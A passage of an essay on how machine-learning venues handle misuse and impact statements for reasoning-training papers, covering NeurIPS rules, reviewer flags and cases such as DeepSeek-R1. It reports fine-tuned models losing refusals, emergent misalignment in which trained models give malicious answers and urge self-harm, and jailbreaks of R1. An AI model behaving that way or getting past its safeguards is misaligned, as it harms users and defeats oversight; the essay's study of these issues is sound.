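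In practice, NeurIPS seldom rejects a paper on ethical grounds. Its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) reserves such rejections for rare cases of gross violation. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year, but only one was rejected on ethical grounds. The chairs accepted eight others on conditions.

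Their figures also show that reviewers raised concerns inconsistently. Two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees agreed to some extent, but not much. These flags covered every kind of ethical issue, including privacy and consent. Reviewers are unlikely to agree more about generic methods while the official texts conflict.

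### Three papers under the rule

The first example is a hypothetical variant of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1. It changes how training treats questions on which every answer the model gives is wrong, and its authors test it on mathematics problems with models anyone can download. The variant is literally a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks, so the authors need not write that a fraudster could use it. "N/A" would still be a poor answer to question 10, since few people who publish a training method believe that it will have no effect on society. "No", with a sentence explaining that the method is generic, fits the guidelines better.

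But the same paper's abstract will probably say that the variant makes language models reason better. Language models are generative models, and the organisers give improving generative models as an example of work with a direct path to harm. Authors can therefore change whether their paper counts as generic or as having a direct path to harm by describing it differently.

The deepfake examples suggest a better test, which is how much work a misuser would still have to do. Someone who wants to make fake videos can use an improved video generator as it is, but with an improved optimiser they would still have to find data, choose a model and train it. The GRPO variant is closer to the optimiser.

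If practice at mathematics also makes a model more persuasive, a misuser may not need any fraudulent training data, which would shorten the path to harm. The phishing test by Zhou and colleagues gave a hint of such transfer. Whether a GRPO variant has a direct path to harm then depends on whether this transfer occurs, and its authors are unlikely to have experimental evidence either way. The guidelines don't specify what they should assume without it.

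Question 11 applies when authors release a trained reasoning model, even if the algorithm that produced it is exempt. Pre-trained language models are the template's first example of a high-risk release, so the authors should describe their safeguards or explain why they have none.

The guidelines are much less clear about which models count as high-risk. A small model that solves school algebra and a large one that finds software flaws are both language models, and the organisers set no threshold of size or ability to separate them. They also don't mention marginal risk, so if an author answers "N/A" because their model is weaker than models already available for download, both that answer and a reviewer's objection to it could be reasonable.

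Authors also judge for themselves whether a safeguard works. They can list a licence that forbids harmful use as a safeguard, even though criminals will ignore it. Safety filters are more effective, but only while the developer runs the model. The NeurIPS template allows this because it doesn't require authors to publish weights. They must give other researchers some way to reproduce or verify their results, but access to a hosted model, limited to registered users if necessary, is enough.

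A reward environment for hacking is the easiest of these cases under question 10. An example is software that simulates company networks with planted flaws and gives a model a reward of 1 each time it steals a hidden file. Training there makes a model better at breaking into computers, which is the environment's purpose, so the path to harm is direct. The authors should list the environment's value to defenders as a positive impact, but they should still describe the path to harm.

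Question 11 fits this paper badly because it covers "data or models" and an environment is mostly software. An author who reads it literally could answer "N/A", although the tasks inside the environment are arguably data. A more serious problem is that authors who withhold the environment because it is dangerous might have their paper rejected for doing so. NeurIPS normally lets authors keep their code private, but not when the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Gated release, which the organisers list among possible mitigations, looks like the best compromise. The authors could publish a description and a few easy tasks, and give the rest to vetted security researchers.

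The code of ethics also prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this could rule out the environment. That is probably not the intention, because under the same code, researchers who expose a vulnerability must follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, which implies that such papers will be published.

### Is the exemption justified?

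The main argument for the exemption is that the warning it spares authors from writing would be useless. Thousands of papers could truthfully state that faster training also speeds up the training of harmful models, so the statement wouldn't help a reader tell which papers deserve attention. A reviewer who had skimmed it a hundred times might also miss the paper with the hacking environment. Prunkl and colleagues list uninformative and overly speculative statements among the risks of the 2020 requirement, along with a false sense of security among people who read them.

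They also describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists applying for funding to list the possible environmental, health and societal effects of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they explained that they lacked guidance and felt unqualified to answer. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. A machine-learning researcher who has to write about biological weapons is in much the same position and will probably do no better without help.

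Ethics reviewers are also scarce. In 2021, the conference had 105 of them, and each flagged paper needed two reviews. This year each reviewer takes up to five papers. If flagged papers still need two reviews each, flagging a thousand more papers on general methods would require 400 more reviewers.

However, researchers who develop general methods often predict benefits. Hecht and colleagues' reply to the charge of speculation still seems right here. If researchers open a paper by promising progress in medicine and science, they have already claimed to know something about distant applications, and they can't fairly call the harmful ones too remote to discuss.

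The reviewing criteria have a similar imbalance. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to judge a paper's significance partly by whether other researchers or practitioners are likely to use its ideas. Wide adoption thus counts in a generic algorithm's favour, while the exemption treats the consequences of that adoption as too indirect to mention. The definitions of the four scored criteria (quality, clarity, significance and originality) do not mention misuse, although reviewers should consider unaddressed ethical problems in the overall score.

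General methods may also do the most harm in total. Suppose a paper on voice cloning adds one unit of expected harm, all through telephone fraud, while a new training method adds a hundredth of a unit for each of the 1,000 projects that adopt it, or ten units in total. The guidelines require a warning only in the voice-cloning paper.

The method's benefits also spread through the same 1,000 projects and may be far larger than the total harm. Another group might have found the method a few months later, in which case publication mostly made the harm happen sooner. These are good reasons to publish a general method. They are also specific claims that authors could make and reviewers could question, but the exemption lets authors leave them out and reviewers not examine them.

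Responsibility is harder to settle. Liu and colleagues point to the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to a system. R1 combined a base model, an algorithm from an earlier paper, rewards that a computer could check and a large amount of training data. If a model built this way helps someone commit fraud, every contribution made the fraud a little easier, but each contributor could correctly say that their own work was generic, and nobody would have described the risk of the combination.

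Removing the exemption would not solve this, because a researcher who develops one component cannot estimate the effect of all of them together. Prunkl and colleagues warn that impact statements may wrongly suggest that individual researchers are the best judges of their work's effects, when reducing harm takes many people with different expertise. They also note that the research is finished by the time anyone submits it to a conference. NeurIPS also lets authors post preprints, so a stricter rule would often change a paper's text after its method is already public.

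The exemption is therefore reasonable for the one sentence it covers, as long as authors don't extend it to the models, data and environments they release alongside an algorithm. The cumulative risk of general methods needs a separate report, in which a group with expertise in security, biology and machine learning could assess reinforcement learning for reasoning as a class. The group could repeat the assessment as the methods improve. A paper on a new GRPO variant could then cite the report and add only what is particular to its own work, such as whether the training weakened the model's refusals.

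## Impact statements in papers on reasoning

Researchers who develop training methods often discuss misuse even where the NeurIPS exemption would let them omit it. *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a typical example, proposes a new way to train reasoning and discusses the method's ethics in two short paragraphs of an appendix.

### An ordinary statement

Feng and colleagues change one step of GRPO, which normally trains on every word of an answer. At each position in an answer, they compare the model's probabilities for the next word with the average across the group of answers. They train only on the 10% of positions where the difference is largest, because they think one line of reasoning branches off from another there. Using four graphics processors, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Averaged over seven tests, the model got 43.0% of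 answers right at the first attempt, compared with 39.4% after ordinary GRPO and 37.8% before any of this training.

Feng and colleagues identify no direct ethical concern, since the method adds no new data, no surveillance capability and no "domain-specific harmful functionality". This is true but does little to settle the question of misuse, because the rule for choosing positions uses only the model's own probabilities, which makes the method as generic as GRPO itself. They also acknowledge that stronger reasoning models can be dual-use, and recommend that anyone who deploys a model trained this way combine it with standard safety evaluations, monitoring for misuse and, in sensitive settings, access controls. They promise to publish the code.

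All seven of the researchers' tests measure mathematics or science. A company that deploys a model would normally run the safety evaluations, but the researchers could have begun them. They had each model from before and after training, and could have sent both versions a few hundred harmful requests, as Yong and Bach did with other reasoning models. The two versions might have differed little, because the researchers started from base models, which rarely refuse requests even before this training, but they could have reported that result too.

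Whoever runs the model as a service decides on monitoring and access controls, and someone who privately trains a model for misuse would face neither. The researchers control access to their own code and plan to release it publicly. But withholding it would achieve little, because the appendix already contains detailed pseudocode and the method needs only a small change to training software that anyone can download.

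The statement omits a better argument for publishing. The method improves on ordinary GRPO by a few points, so someone with the skill and data to misuse it could already get most of the benefit from GRPO. Publishing it therefore probably adds little risk, whether or not anyone follows the recommendations.

### A mitigation aimed at a different danger

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, describe possible misuse in more detail and carry out a mitigation. They trained language models to do machine-learning research. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics, then wrote a task, starter code and a scoring script for each. Automatic checks left 555 tasks that worked from start to finish. GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, and the team trained smaller models from Alibaba to imitate about 17,000 of the better attempts. Scores on a benchmark of research tasks rose by 5.7%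 to 9.1%, depending on model size.

The team warns that malicious people could repurpose such an agent to build surveillance tools, make deepfakes or find software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks. To reduce this risk, it ran its agents in sandboxes, closed environments without open internet access.

The sandbox protects other people's computers from an agent's mistakes during the experiments, but not from a criminal who obtains the trained agent and runs it elsewhere, which is the danger the team describes. For deployment, Cai and colleagues recommend sandboxes, alignment checks and human oversight, all of which depend on other people to carry them out.

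Not releasing the agents would be a stronger barrier. In the NeurIPS checklist attached to the paper, the researchers answer "N/A" on safeguards because they do not currently release high-risk models, and "No" on open code because they have not yet provided a public repository. They present this as unfinished work and do not call it a precaution, so a reader cannot tell whether they considered withholding anything.

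Other people could rebuild much of the system in any case, since the appendix includes the prompts given to GPT-5. OpenAI can cut off a customer who uses GPT-5 for this, but one of the paper's experiments suggests this barrier is weaker than it looks. The team replaced GPT-5's attempts with attempts by Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, and the trained agents still improved by about 3%. The evidence is weak, because scores varied far more than that between runs and GPT-5 still wrote the tasks. Even so, the experiment bears directly on who could copy the work, and the paper's discussion of misuse omits it.

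### From no statement to a demonstrated harm

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 range from having no impact statement to describing a harm that the researchers demonstrated themselves. These examples are too few, and were chosen too unsystematically, to show how common each approach is.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is one of the best-known papers on reasoning training, and it has no impact statement. The team released an algorithm, training code and 17,000 mathematics problems. They used these to raise a 32-billion-parameter base model from near zero to 50% on the 2024 AIME, in half the training steps that DeepSeek had used to reach 47%. The researchers write that others can readily transfer the algorithm to other tasks and that open release lets everyone benefit, but both points also apply to people who would misuse the work.

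The equally well-known *s1* (2025) lists only benefits in its impact statement. The team expects reasoning models to raise productivity and help with scientific breakthroughs, and presents its open release as a remedy for the secrecy around OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. It trained its model on 1,000 worked answers in seven hours of chip time. A later version, s1.1, used answers from R1 and is the model that lost so many of its refusals in the tests by Huang and colleagues. That result was not available in January 2025, but the team could have run a similar test with less work than several of the paper's comparisons took.

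*SATURN* (2025) is closer to a stock denial. It trains models on SAT problems, logic puzzles in which the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. Its response to the checklist question on broader impacts is that the work improves reasoning "without direct deployment or application, and thus does not raise societal impacts concerns", an argument that would excuse nearly every paper on training methods from discussing its impacts.

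*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the cap on how far GRPO-style training may change an answer's probability. The researchers acknowledge that better training may lead to more capable systems with the usual dual-use problems, but they expect no risks beyond those of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in general. This is a claim about marginal risk, and the paper does not estimate how risky that class of methods already is.

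*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) states the same position more bluntly. It studies models that reuse the same layers several times to put more computation into an answer. The paper calls its own societal impact negligible but says the field has "clear potential negative impacts". Both judgements may be right, because of the problem of many hands, in which contributions that are each negligible can add up to harm.

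Some impact statements name specific harms. *LambdaPO* (2026), another variant of group-based reinforcement learning, warns of more persuasive or deceptive systems. R1's persuasion scores in the phishing test support this concern. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) mentions misinformation and cyber misuse. Both groups of researchers leave safeguards to whoever deploys the resulting models. They are right that deployers have more control, but a deployer can also be a fraudster.

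The most informative statements describe a risk specific to the paper. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) tests how well a model reasons by inserting irrelevant or harmful steps into its reasoning. It warns that an attacker could do the same to mislead a model, or to trap it in a loop of repeated text that wastes computing power. *d2* (2025) demonstrates its risk with an experiment. The paper presents a reinforcement-learning method for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one word after another. The team used the technique that had improved reasoning to steer a model towards toxic text, and warns that a harmful reward could amplify harmful output. Toxic text is a mild harm, but the experiment provides evidence for what would otherwise be a general worry about generic algorithms.

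Checklist answers on safeguards vary even when the facts are alike. Neither *BFS-PO* (2026) nor *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) releases data or a trained model, but the first answers "N/A" and the second "No". The difference is harmless here, although counting the answers without reading the explanations would give a misleading total.

Papers that do release something need better reasons for answering "N/A". *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives that answer on the grounds that its selected training datasets are low-risk compared with language models or image generators. That is plausible for questions with an answer key, but less so for worked answers from a strong model. *Learning When to Think* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, also answers "N/A", although it mentions released weights. Its stated reasons are that it only fine-tunes existing models and that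 the weights will follow the original licences. But s1.1 and similar models lost their refusals during fine-tuning, and a licence does not restore them.

### What researchers found in the 2020 statements

NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020, which gave researchers a large collection to study. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos put that year's 1,899 papers in random order and analysed the first 300 statements. One author read the statements and grouped passages by theme, and all three met regularly to check the groups. They stopped at 300 because further statements were adding little.

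Authors often wrote about technical qualities, mentioning efficiency in 30% of the statements and robustness or reliability in 21.3%. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19.3%, and effects on the media, mainly misinformation and deepfakes, in 6%. In 24% of the statements, authors recommended ways to reduce harm and indicated who should act, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or researchers. In another 7.3%, they made recommendations without saying who should carry them out.

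Several of today's stock statements were already in use. Some authors copied the sentence the organisers had suggested for theoretical work, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." One group argued that its method only improved on existing capabilities and was therefore unlikely to aid misuse, much as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* does now. Another wrote that any reinforcement-learning method, including its own, might have military uses.

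*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements still in the proceedings. Their average length was 169 words and the median 138. The researchers assumed that any statement over 60 words was a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classed 185 statements, about 10% of the total, as opt-outs, meaning that the authors had in effect declined to write one. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, compared with 2% in applications. Authors whose work resembles today's papers on training algorithms were therefore among the most likely to opt out, which the organisers had allowed.

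In the same study, synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without any such word. But the result is consistent with Nanayakkara and colleagues' finding that some authors mentioned harms only briefly or not at all.

The requirement itself seems to have had a large effect. In 2020, authors attempted a statement in about 90% of papers, but Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in only about a third of the following year's papers. The two teams counted differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. All of these figures cover machine learning in general and predate reasoning models, so they may not hold for recent papers on reasoning.

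### Are the statements a ritual?

An impact statement is a formality if its authors write it only because the form has a space for it, and nothing about the research or its release changes. One way to test for this is to ask whether the statement would fit another paper. The misuse warning in *LambdaPO* would fit almost any paper on reinforcement learning for language models with the name changed, while the one in *d2* depends on an experiment in that paper.

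The timing also supports the charge. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors probably wrote their 2020 statements near the end of their projects, when it was too late to choose a different question. This was partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the research was already well advanced. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of 50 researchers, cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one.

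The usual reply is that writing a statement makes authors think about what they release. Some evidence supports this. In the same survey, 16% of respondents had sought outside help, and some supporters of the requirement said the thought process was the most valuable part. The longest statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. But neither study of the 2020 statements measured whether writing one led anyone to change a release plan, so that benefit is unproven.

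Defenders can also argue that a statement gives reviewers something to question, as happened with *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026), a paper on models that look up information while they reason. The paper mentions misinformation campaigns and the search for software vulnerabilities as possible misuses. A reviewer objected to a different part of the discussion, the choice to design the method around commercial models that reveal only their finished text. The authors agreed that this was a real drawback and explained how tests on open models partly offset it. The exchange wasn't about misuse, but it shows that a reviewer can get a considered answer about a paper's wider effects.

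A reviewer can challenge an impact statement only if it contains a claim that might be wrong. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* states that its method "does not specifically lower the cost of generating harmful content", although the paper's stated aim is to make training more efficient. A reviewer could ask whether the method would also make training with a harmful reward more efficient, and could cite *d2* as a reason to suspect that it would.

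The criticism that impact statements are a ritual is therefore fair for the stock sentences and most of the general remarks. It is a better reason to ask for specific statements than to drop the requirement. Specific statements take little extra work when researchers have already tested their models, and the 2021 figures suggest that many authors would write nothing without the requirement.

### A stock sentence rewritten

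The sentence in *SATURN* shows how much a specific statement could add. The statement below, including its figures, is invented for an imaginary paper that also trains a model on logic puzzles.

> We trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, and we release the code, the puzzles and the trained weights. People can already download stronger reasoning models, so we expect the weights to add little for someone seeking to misuse them. The code may add more, because it works with any task that a program can check, including an attack on a computer. We did not build or test such a task. After training on puzzles alone, the model answered 22% of 313 harmful requests, up from 5%. We then trained it again with an added reward for refusing such requests, and it answered 6%. Puzzle accuracy fell by one point, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 3%. We release only this second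 model. Anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away, and we cannot see how people use it. We did not test whether puzzle training makes the model more persuasive or more helpful with chemistry and biology.

This statement is slightly shorter than the 2020 average. The authors separate the mitigation they carried out from what they cannot control, and admit what they have not tested. A reviewer could ask which stronger models they mean, whether the 313 requests include serious crimes, or why other researchers need the weights at all.

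The second training run is the expensive part, and a small university group might not be able to afford it. The group could still publish the rise from 5% to 22%, which would warn people planning to build a chatbot on the model.

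## How reviewers raise the concern and authors answer

A reviewer who doubts an impact statement, or finds none, can list misuse as a weakness, ask the authors about it, or raise an ethics flag. Authors can ignore a listed weakness more easily than a question, and only a flag is a request for a specialist.

In its 2025 reviewer instructions, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides an open box for strengths and weaknesses but doesn't expect authors to answer every point. A remark about misuse in that box may lower the score, and the authors may still spend their whole reply on a missing experiment. ICML asks reviewers to save questions for cases where the answer would probably change their evaluation, and to explain how it would, so authors who are asked about misuse can see how their answer could affect the evaluation.

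A reviewer who flags a paper explains the concern in detail and chooses the expertise that an ethics reviewer would need. ICML offers seven categories, none of them called misuse. The closest is "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", which has human rights as its example. A reviewer worried about hacking might instead choose "Privacy and Security", and the paper might then go to a specialist in data protection. The other categories are discrimination, legal compliance, research integrity, responsible research practice and "Other".

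Specialists don't necessarily see every flagged paper. In 2023, the five programme chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations went through 190 flagged papers and decided which to pass to an ethics committee, according to the conference's account of that year's ethics review.

### One paper at three venues

Suppose a team fine-tunes a chat model on worked answers, finds that it reasons better, and releases the answers and the weights. A reviewer suspects that the model now answers many harmful requests it used to refuse, as happened with s1.1.

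At ICML, the reviewer could flag the paper and also ask the authors to compare refusals before and after training. In 2025, authors had two weeks to respond and discuss, which is long enough to send a few hundred harmful requests to two existing models and, with a dataset as small as s1's, to retrain as well. The reviewer instructions attach no penalty to a flag, so its effect depends on the chairs. ICML publishes reviews of accepted papers, but it publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so outsiders may never see an objection that contributed to a rejection.

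*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year, gives every reviewer a field called "Broader impact concerns". It is for ethical problems that the authors should address in a new impact statement or have not addressed well enough in an existing one. In another field, reviewers list the changes they want and mark each as critical to their recommendation or just helpful. The reviewer could mark the refusal test as critical, which would put more pressure on the authors than a listed weakness at ICML. The reviews become public once all of them are in, before the editor decides, and the authors' replies are public too.

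TMLR accepts papers if the evidence supports the claims and some of its readers would be interested. A reviewer who insists on a refusal test therefore has the strongest case when the authors have claimed that their model is still safe. In its ethics guidelines, TMLR says the main purpose of the impact field is to give feedback that improves the paper, and it reserves rejection for rare cases in which authors have violated key ethical principles.

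The same guidelines acknowledge that most papers offer general-purpose methods and that effects on the world often build up over many papers (the problem of many hands). Unlike NeurIPS, TMLR does not exempt generic algorithms, and it expects authors to discuss possible harms "when applicable", without speculating too much.

Researchers who publish another GRPO variant can't estimate their share of any harm from misuse, so a reviewer is more likely to get a useful answer by asking what the paper releases. TMLR is more demanding about attacks. Authors who publish a new way to attack a model should also offer defences or other mitigations, as is standard in computer security.

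ACL Rolling Review is a shared reviewing service for the Association for Computational Linguistics' language-processing conferences. Its ethics reviewers write a separate report and leave the equations and experiments to other reviewers. Under its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, they should tie each problem to the association's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. The guidelines' examples of dual-use problems are failing to consider how applications might cause harm and failing to discuss mitigations, either of which authors could fix by adding a few good paragraphs.

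An ethical issue counts as substantial only if the work increases the risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. By that standard, the imaginary team has a strong defence, because researchers routinely release worked answers and weights. The norm may be too lax, but an ethics reviewer assessing one paper can do little to change it.

One of the sample reviews, about a system that could reveal that people are LGBTQIA, asks for more than a discussion. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release the model, data or code. ACL Rolling Review also gives examples of bad reviews, including one that objects that a paper will lead to biased medical diagnoses. The service considers this a good statement of the problem but an incomplete review, because it doesn't cite any part of the code of ethics or suggest a remedy.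 A review that says only that better reasoning could help criminals is incomplete for the same reasons.

Authors also fill in a checklist, which the ethics reviewers read. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) answered "no" when asked whether they had discussed potential risks. They described their method as simple and training-free, meaning that it gets more reasoning out of a model without changing its weights. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on sometimes affected refusals in the models they tested, so an ethics reviewer could still ask whether the extra reasoning from this method does too.

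### What authors do after a flag

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed flagged papers after review ended. They studied ICLR because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers too. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag, about one in 19. The number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, although the conference also grew a lot.

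Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. The team found later public versions of 446 and checked each against the original objection. In 217, the authors had made no relevant change. In 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. In the remaining 76, or 17%, they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by adding a safety evaluation or restricting access to data.

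The 17% probably understates the effect of flags. The team did not follow flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have had to meet conditions, and it could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. A reviewer of a paper on a training method may have wanted only a discussion of misuse, but an author who added one would still be counted among those who mainly changed the wording. The flags also cover privacy, discrimination and other issues, so the figure for misuse alone could be higher or lower.

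The team also read 25 complete review histories. In most of them, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the rest discussed technical matters. Authors often made partial concessions during the discussion, when reviewers could still raise their scores, and then left them out of the next version. The next set of reviewers may never learn of the earlier objection. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper disclose earlier flags confidentially, and that an independent ethics reviewer assess whatever remains unresolved. This seems especially useful for promises about access to a model or dataset, which are easy to make and to drop.

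### Public exchanges about reasoning papers

Public reviews that raise misuse concerns about reasoning papers are hard to find. Eleven web searches, using terms such as "misuse", "dual use", "negative impact", "broader impact concerns" and "ethics flag", found only one relevant thread on OpenReview, where many conferences host their reviews. The searches did not cover the text of most OpenReview discussions, so there may be more such reviews.

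The thread concerns a paper that ICML accepted in April. In *WS-GRPO*, Mundada, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to stop models from reasoning longer than they need to. They train a second model to compare successive stages of an unfinished answer, and use its judgements to reward the reasoning model for stopping when more steps would not help. In one test on science questions, the average answer shrank from 162 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 20, while accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.6%.

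In the limitations entry of ICML's 2026 review form, one reviewer wrote that a paper did not sufficiently discuss its limitations and "potential social impacts". The reviewer suggested several additions, all about performance, such as explaining that the method doesn't help on every task. The authors promised to expand both discussions and agreed that readers should know where the method works best. That promise was enough for the reviewer, who marked the concerns as fully resolved and kept the score at "weak accept". In their decision, the chairs mentioned the breadth of the experiments and the uneven gains in efficiency, but not social impact. Nobody in the thread mentioned a harmful use.

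Another reviewer entered "Other Expertise" under ethics expertise but described no ethical concern in the public review. The authors' reply covered only technical points, and the reviewer said they were all resolved. The entry may have been a mistake, but if the reviewer did have an ethical concern, readers cannot tell what it was.

Technical questions in the same thread got much better answers. The second reviewer asked what would happen without the explicit penalty on long answers. About two weeks later, the authors reported a new experiment showing that answers to school mathematics problems still shrank from 167 tokens to 91 without it. The reviewer raised the score. Mundada and colleagues also tested other settings and added a comparison with a rival method at reviewers' request.

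A reviewer could have asked an equally specific question about misuse, such as whether the shortened reasoning made these chat models refuse harmful requests less often. That could happen because some safety training relies on a model's reasoning. Testing this would have been no harder than the experiments the authors ran.

### A harmful recipe at *Nature*

*Nature* publishes the referees' reports for some of its papers, including the one on DeepSeek-R1 and *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In the second paper, the training method itself produces a harmful model. Jan Betley and his co-authors fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. The trained models then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, and sometimes urged users to harm themselves. The team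 called this "emergent misalignment". They posted a preprint in February 2025 and put the training data online.

The *Peer Review File* contains two rounds of reports and replies. None of the referees asked whether publishing the method or the data could help someone do harm. One praised the released datasets and the clear instructions for replicating the experiments as a valuable resource.

Referee 2, who came closest to the issue, asked the authors in the first round to connect their finding to realistic threats, and to evaluate defences or explain why none were possible. TMLR expects much the same from authors who publish a new attack. Betley and his co-authors replied that defences were a broad research area that they had no space to cover, and summarised other teams' findings. In the second round, Referee 2 complained that they still hadn't evaluated any defences, and made doing so one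 of four conditions for changing a largely negative verdict. The authors added a paragraph about other teams' mitigations and called anything further out of scope. *Nature* published the paper, which shows that an editor can accept a paper without an experiment that a referee has repeatedly requested.

The reply about realistic threats could have started a discussion of misuse. The authors mentioned attackers who plant bad examples in data that others will train on, and malicious customers who fine-tune a company's model through its paid service. They added that OpenAI's filters for such customers had not flagged the team's own datasets as malicious. No referee asked whether OpenAI knew this, or whether the team needed to publish the exact files that had passed the filters. Perhaps nobody asked because everyone treated the paper as a study of accidents. The authors stressed the difference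 between misuse, where a model obeys a malicious user, and misalignment, where it misbehaves towards an ordinary one.

The answers would probably have supported publication anyway. The preprint had been public for months, and other teams had since released datasets with stronger effects. Referee 2 noted that, on one set of questions, most of the original models gave misaligned answers 3% of the time or less, while later datasets produced rates of up to 40%. A criminal who wants an obedient assistant would also have little use for an erratically hostile one, and methods for training away refusals were already public.

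Planting bad examples in someone else's data is a more serious worry. But follow-up work that the authors cite found that a model became misaligned only when about 75% of its coding examples were bad, or 25% of its medical advice. A saboteur would therefore need to control a large part of the victim's training data. The authors presented these figures as evidence that mixing in good examples is a defence, but they could equally well have used them in a short argument for publishing the method.

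### Making a concern answerable

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use as the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts, and proposes a checklist for language researchers. The definition is a good guide for reviewers because it requires someone acting intentionally and something for them to reuse. A reviewer can add what that person could do with it that they couldn't do before, and what the authors should change.

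Each of these details gives the authors something to dispute or act on. If the reviewer names the likely misuser, the authors can point out that this person lacks the hardware or already has a better tool. If the reviewer names a particular file, the authors can withhold or alter it, whereas they can do nothing about "reasoning" in general. If the reviewer claims a gain in ability, the authors can often measure it. And if the reviewer requests a specific change and the authors refuse, they have to give a reason that the area chair can judge.

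The following comments and replies are constructed, and so is the paper they concern. Its authors release 30,000 science questions with worked answers from a strong model, 4,000 of them in chemistry. A vague comment might read:

> The authors do not sufficiently discuss potential misuse. Better reasoning could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Please expand the broader impact section.

The authors could satisfy this reviewer in a minute:

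> We agree and have added a sentence noting that reasoning models can be misused and that users should deploy them responsibly.

The reviewer can hardly complain, because the authors did what the comment asked. An answerable comment on the same paper takes longer to write:

> I am concerned that the chemistry data could help someone with a chemistry degree and a downloaded model make a poison. Your questions come from public textbooks, but the worked answers are new, and training on them raises accuracy on questions about planning a synthesis from 31% to 48%. Could you compare the data with a published list of controlled chemicals, remove any matches, retrain the model and report the new accuracy? If accuracy changes little, I will recommend acceptance without those items. If it falls sharply, I would ask you to explain which researchers need them and offer them on request.

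The authors now have to do some work, and they can also disagree:

> We found 212 matches and removed them. After retraining, accuracy on synthesis questions is 47%, so we will release the smaller dataset. We have kept the general questions about planning a synthesis because we think withholding our answers to them would protect nobody. A model that anyone can download already scores 66% on the same test, and we have added this comparison to the paper.

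Checking the claims in the reply exposes a weakness in the reviewer's own request to remove the 212 items. The model plans a synthesis nearly as well without them, so the authors lose almost nothing by removing them, but the removal also does little to stop the person the reviewer described. The argument for release now depends on the open model that scores 66%, and the reviewer can ask whether that model refuses such questions and how easily someone could remove the refusals.

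A reviewer writing this kind of comment should avoid explaining how the misuse would work, especially at TMLR, where the review soon becomes public. The authors need to know which file is the problem and why. The reviewer can privately send the editor any details that would help someone misuse it.

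## DeepSeek-R1 at Nature

The referees of the DeepSeek-R1 paper asked about misuse, unlike those who reviewed the paper on emergent misalignment for *Nature*. They pointed out that DeepSeek had not estimated how easily someone could turn R1 into an unsafe model. DeepSeek added a safety report of about eleven pages, in which it candidly reported figures on how R1 behaves with and without the filter that protects its own service. By the time the report appeared, people had been downloading the model for almost eight months.

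### Release in January, publication in September

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January 2025 and released the model, the code, a technical report and six smaller models distilled from R1. It chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter and sell the software and places no limits on its use. In the announcement, DeepSeek invited readers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also changed its terms so that customers of its paid service could train other models on R1's answers.

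Outside testers got past the safeguards in less than two weeks. Dyos (2025) reported their results on 2 February in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals.

Eight specialists reviewed the manuscript for *Nature*, which published it on 17 September. By then R1 was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, with 10.9 million downloads, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Fewer people than that downloaded it, since many users and automated systems download a model more than once.

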